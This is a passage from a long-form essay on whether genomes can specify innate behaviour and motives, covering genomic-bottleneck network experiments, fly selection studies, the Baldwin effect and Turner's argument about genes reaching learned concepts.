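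A dark shape expanding overhead is enough to set off the response, so a mouse doesn't need a circuit for recognising hawks. *The neural circuits of innate fear* notes that some mice react within a quarter of a second, which suggests that the signal passes through little circuitry on its way from the eyes.

Mice do not have the full defensive response as soon as they can see. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* tested mice at 16 days old, only a few days after their eyes opened. Only one of the twelve ran away, although four froze. Ordinary visual experience could therefore help the circuit mature, even if a mouse needs no experience of predators.

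In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues cite a more drastic experiment, in which researchers blocked all activity in the neurons of developing fish. When the researchers lifted the block, the fish could immediately swim and respond appropriately to what they saw. Their neurons had never fired before then, so nothing the fish saw or did could have shaped the wiring.

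### A small network that builds a larger one

Genomes can encode detailed animal behaviour, but we can't tell from animals how much compression this takes, because nobody knows exactly which wiring is needed to dig a burrow or escape. In artificial networks, we can count the connections. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues used a larger *phenotype network* that performs a task and a smaller *genomic network* that only outputs the larger network's weights.

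Every neuron in the phenotype network has a label made of ones and zeros, which show which molecular tags the neuron has or lacks. In the simplest experiment, each label has ten digits. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair produces the whole phenotype network.

The two networks train in alternation:

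1. The phenotype network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task.
2. The genomic network trains to predict the resulting weights from the neurons' labels. It is too small to memorise them all, so it has to find patterns.
3. Its predictions replace the phenotype network's weights, which loses some of the detail.
4. The phenotype network trains again from these new weights, and the cycle repeats. In the image experiments it ran 500 times.

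Shuvaev and colleagues then measured how well the phenotype network performed with weights from the genomic network, before any further training. This initial performance corresponds to an animal's innate ability. The first tasks were to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and to sort small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on either task. Compression here is the number of parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) in the phenotype network divided by the number in the genomic network.

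| Task | Phenotype network's parameters | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after full training, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

One might suspect that the genomic network had only learned what sizes of weight are useful, and not where to put them. To check, the researchers shuffled the weights of an MNIST network among its connections. Accuracy fell to 10%, so the ability depended on the arrangement. (The shuffled network did learn faster than an ordinary random one, so the sizes are worth something too.)

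The genomic network that achieved 94% had 1,973 parameters. Stored at 32 bits each, a common format, they would take up about 63,000 bits, roughly 0.01% of what the constrained part of the human genome could hold. Recognising digits is much simpler than building a burrow, but the figure gives some idea of how little space a specific skill can take.

Animals seldom receive labelled examples, so Shuvaev and colleagues also tried tasks in which a network learns from rewards. One was BeamRider, a video game in which the player shoots down enemy ships. The phenotype network had 3.3 million parameters, and its performance before training stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression, when fewer than a thousand numbers encoded the network.

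Another task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal receives reward for moving forward quickly. Networks trained from random weights often learned odd gaits that earned about as much reward as running, such as tumbling on their heads or flipping onto their backs and sliding. Networks that started from a genomic network, with only 4.9-fold compression, ran normally from the first attempt and did not develop the odd gaits with further training.

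Shuvaev and colleagues think that compression prevented the odd gaits by favouring simple solutions. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line through these points gives 10 as the next number, but a more flexible curve can fit the same four points and give 42 or any other number. A small genome may likewise have no room for solutions that depend on quirks of past experience, and the solutions that remain are more likely to work in new conditions.

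They tested this prediction by increasing gravity by 50%. The compressed network did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. An uncompressed network that had already trained under normal gravity took much longer, apparently because it had to unlearn its odd gait. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the experiment used one simulated body and the main learning curves average only four training runs. Compression also favours whatever takes less information to describe, so it would discourage an exploitative gait only if that gait took more information to describe than running does.

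### Where compression failed to help

Compression did not always produce knowledge that was useful for other tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues used the genomic network from the digit task to set the initial weights of a network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. That network learned somewhat more slowly than one that started from random weights. The researchers suspect that recognising digits is too simple a task to require general knowledge about images.

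On CIFAR-10, the compressed network had a head start but did not learn any faster. When its learning curve was shifted to begin where an ordinary network reached the same accuracy, the two curves matched, as if part of its training had been done in advance. Innate ability can therefore be encoded without also encoding faster learning.

Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers was more successful. Copying all the trained weights reduced training time from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the 92-fold smaller genomic network worked equally well. The benefit came from the early layers, which respond to simple visual features. When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for directly copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers, which are specific to the original categories, made learning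 slower than starting from scratch.

The results also fall far short of the several hundred thousand-fold compression that a human brain needs, reaching about 3,500-fold at best. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to allow more compression, because the smallest possible genomic network grows with the length of the labels. Doubling the number of neurons adds one binary digit to each label but quadruples the number of possible connections. This shows that compact rules can address a very large brain, but not that they would produce useful behaviour at that size.

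A more serious limitation is how the genomic networks were trained. Both networks trained by gradient descent, and each generation's genomic network trained on weights that the previous phenotype network had learned. Animals cannot pass what they learn into their genes, so Shuvaev and colleagues describe the procedure as "biologically unrealistic". They argue that natural selection can eventually have a similar effect, because if learning a skill quickly is an advantage, selection may gradually build the skill into the genes. But their experiments establish only that compact wiring rules for these tasks exist, and selection might not be able to find them.

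Other experiments suggest that a compressed genome can sometimes work better than one that lists every connection. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) evolved simulated animals that had to find food, without using gradients. One group had genomes that listed their networks' connections directly. The other had genomes made of growth rules, similar to those that programmers use to draw realistic plants. After 1,000 generations, the populations with growth rules collected 2.7 times as much food on average, and their results varied much less from run to run. When the best populations of each kind were moved to an unfamiliar maze, those with growth rules collected 5.8 times as much. Compression helped even though these networks were small enough for a genome to list every connection.

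*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a related result by Stöckl, Lang and Maass. They used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the connection probabilities between types of neuron, and obtained networks that could control movement without learning.

### Growth rules closer to biology

Real genomes contain nothing like Shuvaev and colleagues' genomic network. Barabási and Beynon (2021), in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, replaced it with a simple model of how neurons choose partners. Each neuron expresses some genes more than others, and each pair of genes makes a connection between the neurons that express them stronger or weaker. If *X*ᵢₐ is how much neuron *i* expresses gene *a*, and *O*ₐᵦ is the effect of genes *a* and *b* together, then the connection between neurons *i* and *j* has strength

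*W*ᵢⱼ = Σ *X*ᵢₐ *O*ₐᵦ *X*ⱼᵦ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of genes. Training changes the *X*s and *O*s and never changes a weight directly.

This saved little space at first, because the model had to store the expression of every gene in every neuron. On a small digit-recognising network, five genes gave just over 80% accuracy but still needed half as many parameters as the weights themselves. Gene expression in a developing brain varies with position, so Barabási and Beynon then placed the neurons on a grid and let each gene's expression peak at some point and fade with distance. Each gene then needs only three numbers per layer, two for the position of the peak and one for its width, however many neurons the layer has.

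With this change, the model could build a network of about 620,000 weights from roughly 160 numbers, a 4,000-fold compression, and the network still recognised more than 80% of digits without training. Shuvaev and colleagues' method had reached 79% at about a quarter of that compression. Making the model more like biology improved it, presumably because a rule about position suits images, which also have a spatial layout. Using a later version, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) also found in *Complex computation from developmental priors* that the rules favoured simple circuits that adapted well to new tasks.

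Development is also partly random, so genetically identical animals don't end up with identical brains. Lachi and colleagues modelled this by sorting neurons into types. For each pair of types, the genome stores the average connection strength and how much it varies, and each individual's weights are drawn at random from these distributions. On the image tasks, this model performed worse than the original method at low compression but better at high compression.

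Precise control of movement was harder. Even with no compression, a network drawn at random from the genome earned only about 75% of an ordinary network's reward when controlling a simulated four-legged "ant", and about 45% on the HalfCheetah task. Performance fell sharply with fewer than about 16 neuron types. But a genome can pass on an ability without passing on any particular wiring, and the resulting differences between networks can be useful. When the ant's legs were lengthened, some networks drawn from the same genome coped much better than others.

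Copying parts is another way to build a large network from little information, and genomes often evolve by duplicating existing genes. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained a small module on a memory task, then added copies of it as the task became harder. In one task, the network received a stream of ones and zeros and had to report whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The number of digits it had to check increased as the task progressed. A genomic network generated the links between modules.

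When Hamidi and colleagues trained these links directly, the number of parameters grew with every added module, but with the genomic network it stayed almost constant. The generated links were also similar from one module to the next, whereas the directly trained ones had nothing in common. In networks with small modules, the generated links withstood random damage better. The researchers used gradient descent throughout, so their results concern what compact rules can produce, not how evolution might discover them.

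### What the second premise leaves open

Apart from the sequences of proteins, DNA mostly specifies how readily molecules bind to one another. These affinities influence which genes are active in which cells, and a body develops from the combined effect. Zador calls these compact rules a blueprint, but Mitchell and Cheney (2024) object in *The Genomic Code* that no part of a genome corresponds to a particular part of the body in the way that each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building. They also reject the comparison with a computer program, because the genome contains no orderly series of instructions.

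They prefer to compare the genome with the compressed layer of an *autoencoder*, a network that squeezes its input, such as pictures of horses, through a layer with few neurons and then reconstructs it. Individual numbers in the narrow layer rarely stand for a leg or a tail, but the second half of the network can turn them into a picture of a horse. In an embryo, the cells do the decoding. They supply a good deal of chemistry and physics that the genome does not have to describe, and they build more decoding machinery as they divide.

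On this account, the genome contains no description of the finished animal, but it can still determine specific behaviours, just as a compressed image file determines a picture without listing the colour of every pixel. Zador says that the genome encodes wiring rules and not behaviours directly, but he also holds that most behaviour is innate. These claims are compatible as long as the rules reliably produce circuits that produce the behaviour. For example, oldfield mouse pups raised by another species still build their own species' escape tunnel, though their DNA presumably contains no description of it.

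The second premise, that the genome specifies rules by which the brain grows and learns, is therefore sound for any brain as large as a mammal's. But it does not establish how detailed the results of those rules can be. The third premise, that the only motive-related parts a genome can specify are reward circuits and learning biases, does not follow from the need for compression, because genomes have evolved to specify the shape of a burrow despite that need.

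The evidence for innate behaviour does not show that the genome can specify *motives* in the sense of represented goals. An oldfield mouse might dig because it wants a refuge with two exits. Or it might have a strong urge to dig, and movements that happen to produce such a refuge. Measurements of burrow length can't distinguish these possibilities, but giving the mouse a finished burrow could. A mouse that wanted a refuge should stop digging, while one with only an urge to dig should carry on.

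The artificial networks had an advantage that genes may lack when they specify a motive. In the digit experiments, every pixel and output neuron had a fixed label, and each of the ten output neurons stood for the same digit in every generation. A genomic network could therefore learn to connect the right neurons to the output for "2". If the access limit is real, a concept that an animal learns during its life has no such label, however well the genome can compress everything else.

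## Why animals learn: small genomes or changing environments

If a genome can specify an escape tunnel, it is not obvious why animals need to learn anything. One possible answer, based on the bottleneck, is that a genome can't hold everything a brain needs, so the animal has to get the rest from experience. Biologists who study the evolution of learning usually answer instead that the right response often differs between generations or changes within a lifetime, in which case no genome, however large, could specify it in advance.

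Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store seeds for the winter, would have to learn where their seeds are even if their genomes could hold unlimited information. According to Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, they can memorise the locations of several thousand stores. A nutcracker's genome can't contain these locations because the bird inherits it before hiding any seeds.

Zador himself explains learning by comparing a species that achieves 98% of its adult performance at birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the adults perform equally well, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it makes the adults better, as it may when the environment changes quickly. For example, a fruit-eating animal could be born with a tendency to look for trees, but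 it would have to learn where the local fruit groves are.

### When learning pays

The biologist David Stephens argued in *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning* (1991) that we should compare how predictable the environment is across generations with how predictable it is within a lifetime. Learning is most useful to an animal when its ancestors' experience is a poor guide but its own is a good one.

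A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that an insect chooses between two fruits 100 times in its life, and that only one of them is safe for its eggs. Let *p* be the chance that the fruit its ancestors usually found safe is still the safe one. An insect with an innate preference for that fruit makes 100*p* good choices on average. A learner makes its first ten choices at random, then keeps to the fruit that seemed better, which is the right one with probability *r*. It makes 5 + 90*r* good choices, so learning pays if

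5 + 90*r* > 100*p*.

| Environment | *p* | *r* | Good choices, innate preference | Good choices, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost constant | 0.98 | 0.9 | 98 | 86 |
| Changes between generations but not within them | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 86 |
| Changes constantly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

If *p* is above 0.95, even perfectly reliable experience can't make up for the ten choices used to try the fruits. The formula does not include genome size. A larger genome could store more preferences, but it would not contain information about which fruit is safe this time.

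*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) reports a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to whether learning evolves, although the definition of change varies between models. In simulations of foraging animals, *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* found that learning persisted in a wide range of environments, even though it took time away from feeding. However, randomly wired networks gained nothing from learning at first, so the learning period could shrink to zero before learning became useful. The researchers prevented this by fixing the length of the learning period for the first 10,000 generations.

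Even an unlimited genome would not give an animal a ready-made response to every situation it might meet. Animals do have some ready-made responses. Many birds, for instance, begin courtship when the days lengthen. But Kawecki points out that selection has to build each of these over many generations, whereas learning also works in situations that are new to the species. A caged bird can learn to press a lever for food, which extra DNA would not have taught it, because no ancestor's survival depended on levers.

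### Selecting flies for learning

Fruit flies can produce a new generation every two weeks, so researchers can change their environment and see whether learning evolves. In an experiment described in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003), Mery and Kawecki selected eight populations for 51 generations. In each generation, 150 flies per population could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, which tastes bitter. The researchers then replaced both with fresh jellies without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid three to six hours after the quinine had gone, on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an innate preference for either one didn't help. Eight control populations went through the same routine without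 quinine.

At the start, the flies showed no sign of remembering which jelly had been bitter. From about the 15th generation, the selected flies consistently avoided it more than the controls. In later tests, 45 minutes of exposure to a bitter jelly was enough to change the selected flies' preference, while the controls needed 135 to 225 minutes. After longer training, the selected flies avoided the jelly for at least three hours, while the controls stopped within two.

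The selected flies still had the same innate preference between orange and pineapple as the controls, and they disliked quinine as much as their ancestors had, laying less than 2% of their eggs on bitter jelly. They were born with an aversion to bitterness, which was useful in every generation, but they learned which fruit to avoid, because that varied.

The improvement extended beyond these fruits. The selected flies also learned better when choosing between apple and tomato, and Kawecki reports that they became better at associating a smell with violent shaking. Selection can work even faster in other insects. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection* reports that parasitic wasps became significantly better at associating a colour with a place to lay eggs within ten generations.

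Better learning came with disadvantages. Mery and Kawecki made larvae compete for scarce food with a standard laboratory strain. The control populations made up about 80% of the survivors, but the selected populations only about 55%. When food was plentiful, there was no clear difference. The selected females' lives were also 15% shorter than those of the controls, and the males' 10% shorter. Conversely, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that young flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40% less well. Using the ability had a separate disadvantage. When Mery trained selected flies every day, they laid fewer eggs than flies with the same ancestry that had nothing to learn.

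The selected populations descended from flies caught in Basel, which must already have had the genetic variation needed for better learning. Kawecki suggests that wild flies had not evolved better learning because its disadvantages outweighed its benefits. Genome size does not help explain this, since the selected flies and the controls had essentially the same amount of DNA.

### Learning some things more easily than others

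The environment also affects what an animal learns easily. Rats readily learn to avoid a sweet drink if sickness follows it, but not if an electric shock does. *Origins of Knowledge* notes that rats more easily associate shocks with sights and sounds. Biologists call this *prepared learning* and usually explain it by the associations that were reliable for the animal's ancestors. In nature, something a rat has eaten is more likely to make it sick than something it has heard.

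Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested this explanation in 2014 by controlling how reliable the associations were. As *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016) describes, they gave fruit flies two egg-laying sites that differed in both colour and smell. For dozens of generations, colour was the better predictor of which site had quinine, which the flies should avoid, in some populations, and smell was the better predictor in others. According to a report from Dunlap's university, UMSL (2014), some populations evolved to learn about smell better than colour and others the reverse, as the researchers had predicted from their model.

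This is direct evidence that selection can produce a learning bias, as the argument's third premise requires. It also shows that a bias can be quite specific. The flies inherited a tendency to take colour into account, rather than a dislike of a particular colour.

### How learning guides selection

Selection can also make learned behaviour innate. In the 1890s, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others proposed that learning can speed up this process, even though nothing an animal learns enters its genes. This is now called the Baldwin effect. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it with a simple simulation in *How learning can guide evolution* (1987).

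Each individual in the simulation has a network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 ways of setting them is useful. Each connection has a gene with three variants, which make the connection present, absent or open to learning. An individual tries random settings of its open connections, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the useful combination. Fitness ranges from 1 for an individual that never finds it to 20 for one born with it, and is higher the sooner the individual finds it. Offspring inherit their parents' genes but not the settings their parents learned.

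Without learning, selection could not favor correct settings until an individual was born with all of them, because 19 correct settings are no better than none. A population of 1,000 with random settings has about one chance in a thousand of including such an individual. With learning, an individual can succeed if it has no wrong settings and not too many open ones. Hinton and Nowlan began with half of the genes open and the rest split evenly between right and wrong, so about three individuals in 1,000 had no wrong settings. Among these, individuals with more correct settings have fewer combinations to try, so they tend to succeed sooner and leave more offspring, which spreads the correct settings.

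After 50 generations, the wrong settings had almost disappeared, but close to half of the genes were still open. They stayed open because selection weakens as the remaining learning gets easier. An individual with ten open genes and no wrong ones has an expected fitness of about 7.9, and setting one of the ten correctly raises this to 11.7. An individual with a single open gene finds the answer almost at once, so setting that gene correctly raises its fitness by only 0.1%. In a population of 1,000, chance has about as much influence as an advantage that small.

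Every genome in this simulation had room for the complete solution, and the solution never changed. Some learning can therefore persist without a small genome or a changing environment.

Real flies gave a similar result. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) selected flies for laying eggs on the same fruit in every generation. Some populations had a chance to learn that the other fruit was bitter, and others had to rely on innate preference. By generation 46, the populations that could learn had become better at it, although Stephens's reasoning suggests that they should not have, because a fixed preference would always be right. Mery and Kawecki point to an earlier model by Daniel Papaj, in which learning remains useful as long as the innate preference falls short of the best one. After 46 generations, flies selected to prefer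 pineapple still laid only about half of their eggs on it when they had no experience to guide them.

The chance to learn also affected how quickly the innate preference evolved. The original flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange. When Mery and Kawecki selected for pineapple, the populations that could learn evolved a stronger innate preference for it. They laid 45% to 52% of their eggs on pineapple, compared with 41% to 43% in the populations that could not learn. When Mery and Kawecki selected for orange, learning slowed the evolution of the innate preference.

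To explain these results, Kawecki hypothesizes that experience has the most influence on flies with no strong preference. When most flies prefer the wrong fruit, experience would most help the few that are nearly undecided, adding to their genetic advantage. When most flies already prefer the right fruit, experience would most help those with a weaker preference for it, so having better genes would matter less. The evidence is weaker for the pineapple result than for the orange one because an insecticide accident had reduced each group of pineapple populations from eight to four by generation 46.

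### Evolution with every weight in the genome

Hinton and Nowlan's individuals learned by guessing, while the networks in Midler and Vazquez (2026), *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, learned by gradient descent. The genotype was the network's full set of weights. In each generation, the researchers trained every network briefly and then scored it. The three best networks produced the next generation, which inherited their weights from before training, with small random changes. Learning therefore influenced which networks reproduced but not what they passed on, unlike in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments.

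In one task, a network had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved network averaged 5.3 steps, no better than an untrained network's 6.9. In the other task, a network had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. Its error before training stayed the same or rose over 4,000 generations. But training the final network to more than 99% accuracy took 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved. Midler and Vazquez measured this speed-up only on the second task.

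These genotypes were large enough to encode the solutions. When Midler and Vazquez scored the networks without any training, evolution found weights that performed both tasks well. When they scored the networks after training, evolution produced a network that performed badly at birth but could learn quickly. A readiness to learn therefore evolved even though the genome was not small and the task never changed.

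The editors of *eLife*, which published the work, call the evidence incomplete and say it is unclear how far the model differs from earlier ones. One reviewer asked how much of the effect was due to selection. The random changes to the weights might explain it instead, because larger starting weights can make a network learn faster. On the second task, the weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and 4,000 rounds of changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 would have made them roughly ten times as large even without selection. Repeating the experiment with parents picked at random would show how much selection contributed.

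### What the bottleneck is needed to explain

Animals would have reasons to learn even if their genomes were unlimited in size. The worm *C. elegans*, whose genome has room for thousands of copies of its wiring list, can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. The fly experiments show that an environment that changes between generations is enough to improve learning, without any change in genome size.

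But these experiments varied the environment and not the genome's capacity, so they can't show that capacity is unimportant. Shuvaev and colleagues varied the capacity, and on image tasks that never changed, stronger compression left a network with more to learn. Storage limits can therefore create a need for learning even when the environment doesn't change. In animals with large brains, this learning probably covers things that are the same in every generation, such as how objects look from different angles. Nobody has measured how much of a mammal's learning is of this kind.

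The distinction matters for motives because some aims stay the same while the means of achieving them change. Even with an unlimited genome, a fly would still have to learn whether to avoid orange or pineapple. Leaving descendants is more like the dislike of quinine, because selection has favoured it in every generation. Environmental change explains why animals learn how to reproduce in their surroundings, but not why they are not born wanting to reproduce.

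## Whether genes can refer to concepts the brain has not yet learned

To be born wanting descendants, a person would need genes that connect motivation to the concept of a descendant. But a newborn has not learned that concept, so none of its neurons represent it yet. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot make this kind of connection. His is the main argument for the access limit.

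### Turner's argument

Turner's main example is the fear of death. He reasons as follows:

1. People learn the concept of death, and it probably does not form at a predictable place in the brain.
2. A person's genes are fixed before this learning begins.
3. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that fires when the person thinks about death and at no other time.
4. Without such a circuit, genes can't directly make the thought of death frightening.

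He compares the genome to engineers who want to build an AI that values trees. The trained network will probably have a concept of trees, but before training nobody can tell which parts of the network will hold it, or in what form. The engineers therefore can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are.

Turner accepts that genes can wire circuits to the senses, such as a simple detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. He doubts that they can specify circuits that detect thoughts, such as the thought of gaining power, of cheating on a partner or of being swindled. Genes help produce these thoughts because they help build the whole adult brain, but that doesn't mean they can specify detectors for them. Similarly, a training program produces a network's concept of trees without giving the programmer a tree detector.

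This limit differs from the storage limit. A genome could easily hold a list of a thousand neurons, which would take only 37,000 bits at 37 bits per neuron. But the list would have to be different for each person, so more DNA would not help as long as the brain had to learn the concept. An enormous genome could avoid the problem only by building in the finished concept, and even that would fail for some concepts, such as the faces of the particular people who will bring a child up.

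The DNA sequence is fixed before learning begins, but cells use it throughout life. Byrnes points out that innate reward circuits change with age, as when sex drive increases at puberty. A circuit could therefore mature after the brain has learned the relevant concept. This would solve the timing problem, but the circuit would still have to connect to the neurons that represent the concept.

### Three possibilities

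Most people do fear death and care about their families. Turner concludes that at least one of these must be true:

- The genome overcomes the access problem in a way that AI engineers could copy.
- The genome overcomes it in a way that they could not copy.
- The genome does not overcome it for the vast majority of interesting concepts, and the corresponding motives arise in some other way.

Turner favours the last of these. He thinks it would matter as much for AI as discovering a method that engineers could copy. If simple inborn circuits and ordinary learning are enough to make most people care about dogs and families, engineers might be able to give an AI good values without first locating its concepts.

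The possibilities are not mutually exclusive, and one commenter thought that the genome reaches some concepts by rough proxies and fails to reach others. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people at less than 4%. After talking to Ngo, he gave about an 8% chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events, which he lowered to 3% in late August 2022.

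He lowered it partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman cited research by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. This suggests that a behaviour can look hardwired and yet depend on earlier activity, but it is weak evidence about the access limit because pecking doesn't require a learned concept.

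### Where concepts form

Genes would not need a separate address for each person if concepts formed in the same places in everyone's brain. Another commenter suggested that genes might determine where the simplest concepts form, such as the feeling of something hot touching an elbow. If the distances between concepts are also similar in everyone, the positions of the simple concepts would determine the positions of the rest, just as the distances from three known towns determine the position of a fourth on a map.

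Turner had already considered a version of this idea and thought the case of people born blind refuted it. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so he inferred that their concept of a person must form in a very different place. A circuit wired to the usual place would not connect to it. If that circuit were an important reason why people care about one another, people born blind would care less, and Turner assumed they do not.

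The brains of people born blind do change a great deal, according to *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012). Their visual cortex comes to respond to touch and sound, and even takes part in language. When researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses, blind people made mistakes in a task that required coming up with verbs, while sighted people did not. This supports Turner's view that the cortex can learn very different things from different experience.

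But blindness hardly changes which brain regions people use to think about one another. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, found that adults born blind use the usual brain network to reason about what other people think, even when those thoughts depend on seeing. Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo (2020), in *Social cognition in the blind brain*, pooled 17 brain-imaging studies with 212 people who had been blind from an early age. Tasks that involved other people's actions, voices or minds activated much the same network as in sighted people, although the activity was more concentrated on the left side. Blind people also process language in the usual regions, but they use the visual cortex as well.

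Children show a similar pattern. Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, scanned 17 blind and 114 sighted children and adolescents while they listened to stories about people's thoughts, people's appearance and relationships, or physical events. In both groups, the same brain regions responded differently to the three kinds of story, but the differences were smaller in the blind children.

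Blindness seems to affect when children acquire these concepts more than where in the brain they form. In one experiment cited by Richardson and colleagues, sighted children at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7 could reliably predict the actions of someone with a false belief. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, also found that totally blind children aged 7 to 10 did worse than sighted children on such tasks.

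Turner's blindness argument therefore fails as he stated it. A circuit wired to the usual regions could work in blind people too, so the fact that they care about others is not evidence for or against such a circuit. MIT News reported that it was an open question whether genes fix the role of these regions or it depends on other experience, such as language. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence for both. One part of the network already responds to other people's false beliefs in seven-month-old infants, but it becomes specialised later than usual in deaf children who had no early access to sign language.

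A learned ability can also use much the same brain area in most people without any genes for that ability. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a brain region for it, yet print activates much the same small area in most sighted readers. VisionAware, an information site about sight loss, describes an experiment in which eight people born blind read Braille, and the activity this produced peaked in that same area. However, Clements, Saccone and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile word form responses in parietal cortex of proficient blind braille readers*, report responses to Braille words in a different region, which handles touch.

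Either result could occur if reading develops wherever the brain's wiring best connects the sense used for reading to language. Clements, Saccone and colleagues (2025) reported a test of this hypothesis in a second presentation. If it is right, genes can influence where in the brain a learned ability develops by laying out long-distance connections.

Even if a concept forms in the same region in everyone, that region may not be a precise enough location for genes to refer to the concept. Each point in a brain scan combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Byrnes accepts that most people's concept of death may form in the same part of the brain, perhaps even within the same millimetre. But he doubts that it uses the same individual neurons, since people have different ideas of death and young children have none. A square millimetre of cortex contains roughly 100,000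 neurons, so a location accurate to a millimetre would still leave far too many candidate neurons.

This suggests that how well genes can refer to a concept depends on how much brain tissue is devoted to it. Genes could plausibly connect a reward to the regions that are active when a person thinks about other minds. This connection would crudely detect a kind of thought that Turner considered inaccessible to genes. But it couldn't distinguish thoughts about a brother from thoughts about a stranger, or the thought that someone is dying from the thought that they are bored.

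### Finding a concept by what activates it

In another reply to Turner, a commenter proposed that genes could pick out a concept by a few examples, without specifying where the brain stores it. Suppose the genome encoded a handful of pictures of trees. Once the brain had learned about the world, some mechanism could find the neurons that responded most strongly to those pictures. The commenter thought a rough indication of a concept can be enough to select it, but did not think the genome contains actual pictures.

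A simple calculation shows why a few examples might do. Suppose that neurons unrelated to trees each respond to one picture in a hundred, at random. The chance that such a neuron responds to all of six tree pictures is

(1/100)⁶ = 10⁻¹²,

so among 10¹¹ neurons we would expect only 0.1 to do so by accident. At 10,000 bits per picture, the examples would take up about 0.01% of what the constrained part of the human genome could hold. Real neurons are less convenient, because those that respond to bushes or telegraph poles will respond to some trees as well. The genome would need further examples to exclude them.

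The brain would also need a way to carry out the search. It could combine an inborn detector that responds to roughly the right things with connections that strengthen between neurons active at the same time. A newly hatched chick may learn to recognise its mother in a similar way.

Death is harder for genes to indicate than trees, which have a typical appearance. The commenter suggested that genes could indicate death as what follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves a creature unable to act. Turner objected that many of these concepts are also learned, so genes would have to locate them first. Pope, who worked with Turner, added that ideas of death vary between cultures and that adults often have to explain to children that death isn't a long sleep. He argued that if an aversion to death were inborn, children should dread it as soon as they understand it.

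The commenter replied that only the core of the concept has to be the same everywhere. A person who believes in ghosts still knows that a dead lion can't attack, and so has the part of the concept that mattered to human ancestors. This answers the point about culture well. But Pope also argued that people would dislike death even without a special circuit for it, because death would prevent them from getting everything else they want. The commenter conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears. If so, the fact that nearly everybody fears death doesn't show that genes have located the concept of death.

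Turner agreed that selection by example is possible in principle but thought it unlikely to explain much of human motivation. His case is strongest for concepts remote from the senses. A rotting corpse has a distinctive smell that genes could use, but nothing looks or smells like one's own death forty years from now. Other commenters think genes reach such concepts through bodily signals like a racing heart. The access limit therefore prevents genes from specifying where the brain will store most concepts, but it doesn't rule out every way of connecting a motive to them.

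### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner's argument would also rule out the evolution of hearts and spines, since their finished designs can't be written back into the genes either. Hearts improved because selection kept the variants that happened to build better ones, and Miller saw no reason why fears couldn't evolve the same way. He added that we may find it hard to imagine how genes could produce a fear of death, but we can't fully explain how they produce a finger either.

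Turner agrees that selection can favour genes that lead people to avoid dying. His argument is about what those genes build. The heart and the circuit for blinking each grow in the same place in every embryo, and the circuit works at birth. But people can come to want dollar bills only after learning what money is, even if genes affect how much they end up wanting them.

Miller answered that animals reliably respond to predators, mates and offspring, so the limit can't be very restrictive. Turner replied that we would not notice the failures. He imagined frogs that learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly but never evolve a dread of it, because the undercurrent has no distinctive look or feel. A biologist would see the frogs' many useful fears and not think to look for the missing one. This reply is reasonable, but it also means that observing successful adaptations can't confirm Turner's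 view.

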